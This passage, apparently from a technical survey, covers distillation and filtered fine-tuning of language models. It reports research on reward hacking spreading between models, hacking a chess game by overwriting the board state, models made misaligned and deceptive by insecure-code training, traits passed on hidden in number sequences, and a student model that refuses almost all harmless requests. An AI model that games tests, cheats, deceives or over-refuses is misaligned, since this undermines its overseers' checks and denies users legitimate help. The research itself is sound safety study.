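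The researchers trained with policy gradients rather than rounds of filtering, but by the identity above, the first update on freshly filtered answers points in the same direction as a policy-gradient update. The setting is tiny and the researchers planted the errors themselves, so the figures may not carry over to large models. The results still show that counting a grader's mistakes is not enough, because removing the shared mistake left the model up to 38 points more accurate than removing an equal number of scattered ones.

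Designers can also add a second filter. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) first keeps the responses with correct final answers, then uses their gradients to discard those that look like hacks. The remaining responses passed counterfactual tests 88% of the time, compared with 71% for those chosen by another detector. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead retrains the grader to give doubtful answers low scores, and reports that selecting with this grader produces better summaries.

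Selection can also change behavior that nobody meant to grade. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used an outside reward model to select training answers from models with known faults, and found that the effect on misalignment depended on the fault. For reward hacking, misalignment fell in 13 of 20 runs, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A later section covers traits that survive even when every kept answer looks correct.

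### One pass and many rounds in practice

If the grader is fixed and the model sometimes solves a prompt, one round of exact training would make it solve that prompt every time. Later rounds help mainly because real training is inexact and because training on easy problems can help the model start solving harder ones.

In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 4B, a small language model, on its own valid plans for three kinds of puzzle. In each round the model attempted 1,000 tasks, a program checked the plans, and the next generation trained on the valid ones from all rounds so far. If the model had solved a task more than once, they kept only the shortest plan. After five rounds, the model solved 196% more tasks in Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks), 401% more in Rovers (robots on Mars) and 196% more in Sokoban.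 Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

The plans also became longer. In Blocksworld, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. Every update used ordinary next-token prediction, with no search program or outside expert to supply the plans. However, Corrêa and colleagues tested each generation on the same tasks that had provided its training data, so the model had already practiced many of the tasks it later solved.

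More rounds of rejection fine-tuning do not always help. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) put a conversational agent through two rounds. Both resulting models beat the starting model, whether users' words arrived as a stream or in complete turns, but the first round's model did better at streaming than the second's, scoring 70.3%. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on filtered successes often comes close to stronger RL baselines.

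Corrêa and colleagues warn that this loop can run without anyone intending it. Users publish the model outputs they like, and developers later train on text from the web, so the users' choices act as an implicit reward. Biases in those choices could build up over generations and work against safety training, though the planning experiments did not test this.

A related failure has appeared in RL that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In *SeRL* (2025), a run without a difficulty filter kept increasing its average reward, but its accuracy on MATH-500 fell sharply after around 100 steps. Removing prompts that were too easy or too hard prevented the collapse.

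## Distilling agents and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

A model trained with RL has learned from many attempts which early steps lead to good results later. Developers can transfer much of this to a second model (the student) by training it to match the outputs of the first (the teacher), which is called **distillation**. The student's loss can cover one action or token at a time because the teacher's training has already linked early steps to later rewards.

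### Game-playing agents

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, tried this on Atari games. Their teachers were deep Q-networks, which had learned through RL to predict each action's discounted future return from recent screen images. Each teacher played its game while the researchers stored the images and the predicted action values. The students then trained on this data with one of three losses:

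- **Hard labels.** The student predicts the teacher's highest-valued action, with the cross-entropy loss.
- **Squared error.** The student predicts the values of all the actions.
- **Full distribution.** The researchers turn the values into probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), and the student matches those by minimizing a KL divergence.

Action values in these games are often nearly equal, because the action taken in a single frame rarely changes the return much. If two actions are worth 20.00 and 20.05, a student that predicts 20.025 for both has a squared error of only about 0.001, but it can't tell which is better. Hard labels instead mark the top action as the only right answer, even when the teacher's preference is noise. A softmax over the values with temperature τ = 0.01, the setting that worked best, gives the better action a probability of 99.3%. If the values differed by only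 0.001, the probabilities would be 52.5% and 47.5%.

The table gives each student's score as a percentage of its teacher's. The test games started from positions that human experts had reached, so a student could not succeed by repeating a memorized opening.

| Game | Squared error | Hard labels | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
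| Pong | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q\*bert | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |

Students can also be much smaller than their teachers. Across ten games, students with a quarter of the parameters outscored their teachers on average, and students with 4% of the parameters averaged 84% of the teachers' scores. Rusu and colleagues point out that a network has to represent a series of policies while it learns by RL, whereas a student only has to represent the final one.

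### Written reasoning as a target

Developers of language models have used similar targets. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) traces how distillation moved from matching a teacher's softened probabilities to training on complete texts the teacher wrote, and then to querying the teacher on texts the student had begun. A token sampled from the teacher is a noisier label than the teacher's full distribution, but the average loss is the same.

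A teacher's text is a more useful target when it includes the teacher's reasoning. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model rewarded only for correct final answers and for following a required format. During RL, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to write "wait" much more often when going back over its work. The model got no reward for the word itself, so RL presumably made it more common because rechecking led to more correct answers. A student trained on such text lowers its loss by predicting "wait" wherever the teacher would write it, and doesn't have to discover for itself that rechecking helps.

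DeepSeek's developers built a dataset for this purpose while training DeepSeek-R1, the successor to that model. They sampled several responses per prompt from a checkpoint taken after the first of two RL stages, kept only the correct ones, and removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 samples. They added about 200,000 more on subjects such as writing and translation, mostly from the pipeline for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Elsewhere the paper describes all 800,000 as generated with DeepSeek-R1, but its detailed account gives these other sources. The samples average 5,355 tokens, so one pass over them sums about 4.3 billion one-token losses.

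The developers fine-tuned six open models on this data, without RL. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt on the mathematics and science tests from the previous section and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
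| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, RL instead of distillation | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

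The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did much worse on science and programming. So a student can learn a teacher's way of working through problems and still lack the knowledge to apply it in every subject.

The 32B model trained directly with RL for more than 10,000 steps scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than its distilled counterpart. But the distilled model learned from a teacher with 671 billion parameters that had itself been trained with RL. The result shows that copying a skill can take much less compute than discovering it, once another model has learned it. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that RL on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and that their responses tended to become repetitive as they grew longer.

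A capable student may need far fewer examples. Qin and Springenberg's 32B model more than doubled its AIME 2024 score after ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,000 reasoning traces. Later gains require more examples. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an 8B model that reached 60% after training on a teacher's responses to 400,000 prompts. The researchers estimated from the trend that reaching 70% would take about 2 million.

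### Forward and reverse KL

Training on a teacher's samples minimizes the **forward KL** divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), which averages over what the teacher does, while the **reverse KL**, KL(student ‖ teacher), averages over what the student does. Both are zero for a perfect copy, so the choice between them matters when the student cannot match the teacher or has not done so yet.

Suppose a teacher driving toward a tree steers left or right with equal probability and almost never goes straight. A limited student can only learn one of two policies:

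| | Left | Straight | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | | |
| Student that picks a side | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Student that spreads out | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL favors the student that spreads out, because the student that picks a side almost rules out a turn that the teacher makes half of the time. The student that spreads out hits the tree in a third of its attempts. Reverse KL penalizes actions that the teacher would rarely take, so it favors the student that picks a side. That student loses the option of going right, which could matter if something blocked the left.

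A student trained with reverse KL is also slow to learn actions to which it gives low probability. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) shows that the push on a token's score under reverse KL is proportional to the student's probability for that token, while the push under forward KL is the teacher's probability minus the student's. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives one of them 90% while the student gives it 0.1%. The push on that token's score is about 0.90 under forward KL and 0.009 under reverse KL.

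In one experiment, a small student model had to learn programming interfaces released after its training. When trained with forward KL, or with an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, it soon named the right interface as often as the teacher did. Reverse KL alone was much slower. When the student already had some competence at a task, reverse KL did as well as forward KL or better.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

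The Atari and DeepSeek students learned from situations that their teachers had reached. In **on-policy distillation**, which applies DAgger's idea to language models, the student trains on text that it has written itself. Strauss and colleagues used this method in the programming experiment. In Thinking Machines' version, the student writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability that it would have given to each token the student wrote. The score for token $y_t$ is

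$$\log \pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the prompt and everything the student has written so far. A token that the student gave 50% and the teacher 5% scores −2.3. If the teacher gave it 90%, it scores 0.59. Training then raises the probability of tokens with high scores, using the same update rule as RL. On average, this lowers the reverse KL at each token.

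The report states that the discount factor is zero, so the student's update for a token does not depend on anything that comes later. A footnote adds that a discount factor above zero would be more correct mathematically but did not improve performance in practice.

In one example, a student model has to say how many whole ice cubes are left in a frying pan. It treats the question as arithmetic and does not account for melting. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly, gives useful feedback at the points where the response could have gone another way, by assigning low scores to the tokens that begin misleading phrases. It does not penalize the wrong final answer, which is entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

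The method also takes little compute. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen3 developers in which 17,920 hours of processor time on RL raised a student from 55.0% to 67.6% on AIME 2024, while 1,800 hours of on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4%. Thinking Machines' own student went from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. These figures don't include the compute used to train the teacher.

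### Why a discount factor of zero can be enough

The formula from the previous section for the best policy near a base policy μ explains how such a loss can carry foresight. Suppose RL has produced exactly that policy as the teacher, and the student starts out as the base model. The student's score for an action is then

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\mu(a)}=\frac{Q(a)}{\beta}-\log Z$$

In the spend-or-save game with β = 1, the teacher saves with probability 0.88 and the student with probability 0.5. Saving scores 0.57 and spending scores −1.43, a difference of 2, which is the same as the difference between the action values. The teacher's probability reflects the reward of 3 for collecting, so the student gets credit for saving before it has collected anything. The formula also works over many steps if Q includes the later penalties for moving away from the base policy. Real RL only approximates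 this ideal teacher.

In an experiment close to this setup, Thinking Machines trained an 8B base model with RL on mathematics problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, whereas RL had taken 70. Training the student on different responses to a single prompt was enough to roughly match the teacher, so the student had not just memorized answers to the test problems.

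Traits of whole responses can transfer in the same way. The research group LMSYS (2026) trained a student model on token scores from a teacher that reasoned more briefly, with the reward for solving the task set to zero. The student learned to reason more briefly and maintained its performance.

A longer-horizon loss can even do worse than a one-step loss. The per-token reverse KLs along the student's own texts add up to the reverse KL between complete texts, but training can assign credit for that total in different ways. With a discount factor of zero, each token's score includes only the student's disagreement with the teacher at that token, while the sequence-level version also includes the disagreement at all later tokens.

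Strauss and colleagues compared these on a path of 15 left-or-right choices, where the goal is to go left every time. The teacher goes left with probability 99.99%, but if the first step was to the right, it chooses at random from then on. An untrained student chooses at random everywhere, so it matches the teacher after a wrong first step, but after a correct one it disagrees at each of the next 14 steps, for a total penalty of about 55. The teacher's preference for left at the first step adds only 9.2 in favor of going left, so the sequence-level loss trains the student to go right.

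The transformer they trained this way did go to the right at first, and corrected itself only after learning the later steps. With the token-level loss, the same kind of model quickly reached the teacher's success rate. For an idealized student, they also prove that the time needed can grow exponentially with the square of the path's length under the sequence-level loss, but only slightly faster than linearly under the token-level loss.

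The same effect appeared when they trained a student on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests, but the sequence-level student refused nearly all of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so they leave little room for later disagreement. Students trained with token-level losses moved toward the teacher's refusal rates.

Strauss and colleagues show that when the student cannot carry out the teacher's preferred approach, the sequence-level loss, which accounts for later steps, can favor another approach that the student can complete, while the token-level losses keep pushing it toward the teacher's. Miłosz and colleagues raised a similar problem for chess students that copy a sacrifice but cannot find the moves that justify it.

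### When the teacher's scores stop helping

A stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used the distilled 1.5B Qwen model from the table above as the student. When the teacher was a copy of that model with further RL, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. When the teacher was the distilled 7B model, which scored slightly higher than the RL-trained copy, the student did not improve. After further RL, the 7B model was a much better teacher.

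Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher and student need similar ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have learned something absent from the student's training. They are less sure why the ordinary 7B teacher fails. On average, it gives higher scores to the student's correct responses than to incorrect ones, about as reliably as the successful teacher does. The scores at different tokens may push the student in conflicting directions and cancel out, but the researchers did not test this directly.

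The teacher's advantage also shrinks as the student's text gets longer. Li and colleagues took student responses of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points above when it took over after 16,000. Such long responses may come from unusually hard problems, but training showed a similar pattern. Students did best when responses were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. Training became unstable with limits of 10,000 or 15,000, and in the 15,000-token run the instability started at the ends of responses and spread backward.

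A per-token loss also gives long responses more weight. In an experiment in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), 36% of the student's responses were correct, but these contained only 26% of the tokens because wrong responses were longer. In the same paper, even on prompts that the teacher solved in all four of its attempts, the teacher's probabilities did not always steer the student away from a failing line of reasoning.

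*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a teacher's scores may differ from a student's because of style, and that only some differences improve the student's chance of a correct answer. The loss does not distinguish a stylistic preference, such as "therefore" over "so", from a preference for the right equation.

### Forgetting and the source of the text

Fine-tuning on new material can damage skills that a model already has. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chat, then tried to restore its ability to follow instructions by distilling from the original model:

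| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The distillation prompts had nothing to do with the documents, and the model kept what it had learned about the company.

Thinking Machines also cites *RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues, for the finding that RL causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on fixed text. The two methods differ in both the loss and the source of the text, so comparing them cannot show which difference is responsible. On-policy distillation helps separate the two. It restored the lost behavior even though its discount factor is zero, so a short-sighted loss is not enough to explain the forgetting.

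Training on fixed text can make a model worse even when the text starts out on-policy. The researchers sampled responses from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them. The model's instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate, although on average the samples matched what it already did. They suggest that random differences between batches shifted the model slightly, so the stored responses were no longer on-policy. On-policy distillation avoids this by sampling new text from the model during training and comparing it with a fixed teacher. The experiments changed both the direction of the KL and the source of the text, so they do not fully isolate the effect of fresh text.

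### What the student does not receive

The targets do not include the teacher's reward. Li and colleagues found a clear sign of this when they took the 1.5B model that had gone through further RL and distilled it toward its own earlier version. The model lost everything it had gained from RL. A 7B teacher that scored slightly higher than the student caused almost the same decline. Continued RL would have penalized the falling accuracy, but the distillation loss kept improving as the student became more like its teacher.

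Thinking Machines calls this kind of score "unhackable" because a student can get a low reverse KL only through behavior that the teacher is likely to produce. But if the teacher learned to exploit a mistake in its own reward, a student that exploits it too gets an equally good score.

The student also misses the teacher's exploration. Thinking Machines describes RL as using most of its computation to search for strategies, and distillation as a shortcut to the final one. Skipping the search saves computation but leaves the student with no record of the strategies that failed. Scoring the student's own samples doesn't replace the search, because the teacher can only score tokens the student has written. Thinking Machines therefore usually fine-tunes on teacher-written text first, which makes the student more likely to write unfamiliar tokens. Li and colleagues found that starting with 200,000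 teacher responses gave better final results than on-policy distillation alone.

A student that trains only on the teacher's texts gets no corrections for mistakes that the teacher never makes. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example in which every correct text is all a's or all b's, and the student fills in hidden positions over two rounds. When everything is hidden, each position is equally likely to be an a or a b, so a student that fills in several positions independently soon produces a mixture. No training example contains a mixture, so a student can have zero loss and still continue badly from one. The paper proves that such a student can produce a correct text of n symbols with probability at most 2(3/4)ⁿ, which is about 0.6% for 20 symbols. An ordinary language model could avoid this failure because it generates one symbol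 at a time, based on the symbols before it.

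## Unwanted traits that pass from teacher to student

A distilled student can pick up bad habits that its teacher learned through RL, such as cheating on coding tests. If the teacher cheats in some of its answers, the student learns to cheat by copying them. It may also start to misbehave in situations that the answers did not cover. Even if developers delete every answer that involves cheating, training on the rest can still make the student more likely to cheat.

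Developers can filter out the cheating they recognize, but a filter offers less protection against misbehavior that the data never show.

### From demonstrated hacks to other misbehavior

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues studied how far demonstrated cheating spreads. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a forum post that reviews this research, they fine-tuned models on toy conversations in which the assistant exploits the way its work is graded. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. The models then hacked on tasks they had not seen, including more realistic ones and ones with more blatant hacks. Some, but not all, also became misaligned in other ways.

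Nobody rewarded these models for hacking, so a one-step loss on demonstrations was enough to spread the behavior. The demonstrations fit both a narrow rule, such as "stuff the essay with the keywords the grader counts", and a broad one, such as "do whatever scores well". The two rules lead to very different behavior in other settings.

The same post describes an earlier experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that humans should be enslaved. This effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen models.

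Results from one model do not reliably carry over to another. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, supervised fine-tuning made GPT-OSS models hack across problems much more readily than it did Qwen 3 models. The link between hacking and wider misbehavior also varies. A forum post reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute trained four open models with RL, they hacked consistently but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests.

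The training prompt also matters. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, and did not rise in runs where models never learned to hack. But models became much less misaligned if their training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The prompt explains the hacks, so training has less effect on the model's behavior under other prompts.

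### Traits carried by unrelated numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can acquire a trait from targets that have no apparent connection with it. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment with the original code:

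1. A system prompt makes the teacher love a particular animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
3. A student that starts from the same model trains on 10,000 of these answers, without the system prompt.
4. A control student trains on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt.
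5. The researchers ask both students for their favorite animal.

Cloud and colleagues also tested whether misalignment passes from teacher to student, and whether code and written reasoning can carry traits. In the reproduction, the effect appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B, and it was largest for preferences about politicians. When the teacher's prompt favored Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals.

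Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's sequences from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50. The signal seems to be concentrated in a few token positions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that most of the effect disappears if training skips the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens.

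A trait can also pass beyond the first student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student became the teacher of the next, and traits that reached the first student weakened only slowly in later students.

### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues' theory attributes the effect to the initial weights that teacher and student share. According to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher.

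A simplified derivation shows why. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changed its weights by a small amount Δ. Its output on some unrelated prompt then changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each weight affects that output. The student starts from the original weights and takes one small gradient step toward the teacher's output, with squared error as the loss and η as the step size. The step is $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

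$$\Delta\cdot\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves opposite to the teacher, and it moves partly in the same direction if the trait affected the output at all. If the teacher changed by a single small gradient step that strengthened the trait, the student's step does not weaken the trait and usually strengthens it slightly.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The weight a sets how much the model likes owls, and the model's answer to a number question is a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, so it now answers 1. A student that starts with both weights at 0 is then trained to answer 1. Both weights affect the answer equally, so training raises each to 0.5, and the student acquires half of the teacher's liking for owls even though it was trained only on a number. But if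 the student is a different model, whose answer is b − a, the same training moves a to −0.5 and b to 0.5, so it likes owls less than before.

Most tests between different large models have found no transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), OLMo and Qwen models did not pass a love of cats, dogs or tigers to each other.

Tang and colleagues found weak exceptions in much smaller models, with 160 million parameters. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student came from the same model, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When the models had different initial weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Chance would not explain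 even the 19% rate, so shared weights make transfer much more likely but are not required.

Transfer between different models was more reliable with on-policy distillation that used the teacher's full probabilities. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This transfer is easier to explain because the probabilities include words that never appear in the text. The teacher can raise the probability of "bear" at every position, and a filter applied only to the text will not detect it. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply, and between two models of different sizes it almost disappeared in one direction.

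### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's capacity depends on a setting called its rank. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1. However, Tang and colleagues later observed transfer in a small model after training all its weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

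Nief and colleagues found that the student's behavior depends heavily on its system prompt. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. When they asked the student about animals, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves under that same prompt, compared with 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

This makes accidental transfer less likely to show up in ordinary use, where prompts often differ from those in training. It also makes transfer harder to rule out, since this student would have passed a safety test that used the wrong prompt.

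### Skills, triggers and cheating at chess

A favorite animal is a simple trait that a prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex traits in Qwen models with 9 to 35 billion parameters.

One of their teachers cheated at chess, playing against an engine it could beat only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the state of the board. The researchers used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations, to make the teacher hack in nearly every game. They then trained students on 100,000 of the teacher's number sequences, using the teacher's next-token probabilities as targets. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%. The untrained model tried to hack in 10.9% of games, and students of control teachers in at most 7.3%.

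These hacks can take several actions, so the number sequences passed on a tendency toward multi-step cheating. But the untrained model already hacked sometimes, so the student did not have to learn the strategy from the numbers. Each student played only 64 games, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Other experiments came closer to transferring something new:

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Before | After | Teacher |
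|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% correct | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French after a female name | Number sequences | About 0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Predicting the outputs of a random neural network | Word lists and answers to unrelated instructions | Almost no valid answers | 38% of variance explained | 92% |

The random network is the strongest evidence of a new skill, because no existing text could have taught the model this function. The student beat the best linear prediction, which explains 27% of the variance, but only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the words the teacher wrote learned the answer format and nothing useful about the function. The French habit did pass through sampled numbers, but this took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000.

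The results also show that the student learned something more general than a single steering vector at one layer could provide. This limits the proposal in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that fine-tuning gives the student something close to a steering vector for the trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained such a vector directly on the random network, and it did as well as the student on ordinary test inputs. When they added 0.5 to every input, however, the vector explained only 11% of the variance, while the student still explained 29%.

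Letter counting did not transfer to a student from another model family, Nemotron, although that model could learn the task from direct examples. The researchers call their results an existence proof. They do not know why transfer is strong in some setups and weak in others. Some of the stronger results used a restricted form of LoRA that is rarely used in practice.

### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

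The training targets in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) concern reward hacking but contain only honest final answers. Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one incorrect test case, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the incorrect one. When a system prompt told it to pass the tests even if that required a special case, it hacked 28% of the time.

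They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and checked the results with a language model and by hand, which left 146 answers. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more than the original. A model trained on honest answers with the prompt left in hacked less.

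The filter judged only the final code, while the loss also covered the reasoning before it. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Some discussed working around the wrong test but were followed by correct code. Training on such reasoning without the original prompt to explain it makes the model more likely to produce it unprompted. Inoculation prompting instead adds an explanation to the context.

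Suppose a model considers the tests in 10% of its answers and hacks in 60% of those, for an overall hack rate of 6%. Training it only on honest answers might lead it to consider the tests in 50% of its answers and hack in 30% of those, which would raise its overall hack rate to 15%. If the model already considered the tests in every answer, the same training would cut its hack rate from 60% to 30%.

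The results on other models fit this pattern. Training on the same 146 answers increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Even in those two models, removing the prompt led to more hacking than leaving it in. Since this difference appeared in every model tested, Azarbal and colleagues conclude that hidden signals specific to GPT-4o-mini cannot be the only cause.

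Commenters suggested training on the code without the reasoning, which would show more directly what caused the effect, and Azarbal agreed the test would be valuable. The experiment covers one kind of coding problem, and the researchers do not think this mechanism explains why leading models reward hack today. The experiment does expose a gap in pipelines like DeepSeek's, which kept reasoning samples when their final answers were correct, because reasoning that reaches a correct answer can still teach unwanted behavior.

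### Students that leave abilities behind

Distillation can also remove unwanted abilities. Developers sometimes try to make a model unlearn a dangerous subject by fine-tuning it to perform badly on that subject. The ability usually returns after a little more fine-tuning, which suggests that the training only suppressed it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student inherits the suppressed ability.

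The researchers began with an ideal case. One small model learned English and Korean, and a second model, the teacher, learned only English. The researchers trained two students to match the teacher's outputs on both languages, one starting as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both came to match the teacher almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained each student on Korean, the one that had started as the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights took about as long as the teacher.

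The per-step loss did not distinguish between these students. Suppose a bilingual model's skill in Korean is a weight of 1, and unlearning adds a second weight of −1 that cancels it. The model's visible skill is 0, which matches the teacher, so training on this loss changes neither weight. A little training that removes the −1 brings the skill back. A fresh student reaches the same visible skill with both weights at 0, so it has no hidden skill to recover.

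Lee and colleagues then used ordinary unlearning methods to produce the teacher. Distilling it into a fresh student made the unlearned skill much slower to restore, both for Korean and, in a second experiment, for multiplication and division. One of the three unlearning methods did less well on arithmetic, where it had suppressed the skill less cleanly before distillation.

Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

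$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to erase. Damaging the model more made the ability harder to restore, but the damage took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining without the unwanted data and used 60–80% of the compute.

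On Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model, it also slowed the return of knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. But the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did not train the damaged model for long enough.

### Why distillation can both pass on traits and remove abilities

The experiments differ in where the student starts, what the targets cover and what the researchers measure:

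| Experiment | Student starts from | Targets | Result measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess hacking, Dubiński and colleagues | The teacher's base model | Numbers | Student hacks more often |
| Honest code, Azarbal and colleagues | The teacher's base model, or a related one | Honest answers with the teacher's reasoning | Student hacks more often than with the prompt left in |
| Unlearning, fresh student, Lee and colleagues | Random weights | Outputs on permitted and forbidden subjects | Student relearns slowly |
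| Unlearning, bilingual student, Lee and colleagues | The model with the unwanted ability | Outputs on permitted and forbidden subjects | Student relearns quickly |

Starting a student from weights it shares with its teacher strengthens the transfer of traits through unrelated data and lets the student keep a suppressed ability. Starting from random weights removes most of what both effects depend on. DeepSeek's students fall in between because they started from Qwen and Llama models, which had their own pretraining. Thinking Machines distilled an RL-trained model into a fresh copy of its base model, which is closer to the setups where hidden transfer is strongest.

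It matters whether the training data covers the behavior in question. The unlearned teacher's outputs included direct examples of poor performance on Korean text, and the fresh student learned the behavior from them. The number sequences contained no examples of how to answer questions about animals or play chess, so a student's behavior on those tasks depended on how training on numbers changed the rest of the model.

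Lee and colleagues also measured how quickly a student regains an ability that its teacher no longer displayed, whereas the other experiments looked for traits that the teacher did display in some situations. Starting a student from random weights does not prevent it from learning traits that its teacher displays. If the teacher's answers included cheating on tests, the student would learn the cheating too.

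### Whether a long-term goal can pass to a student

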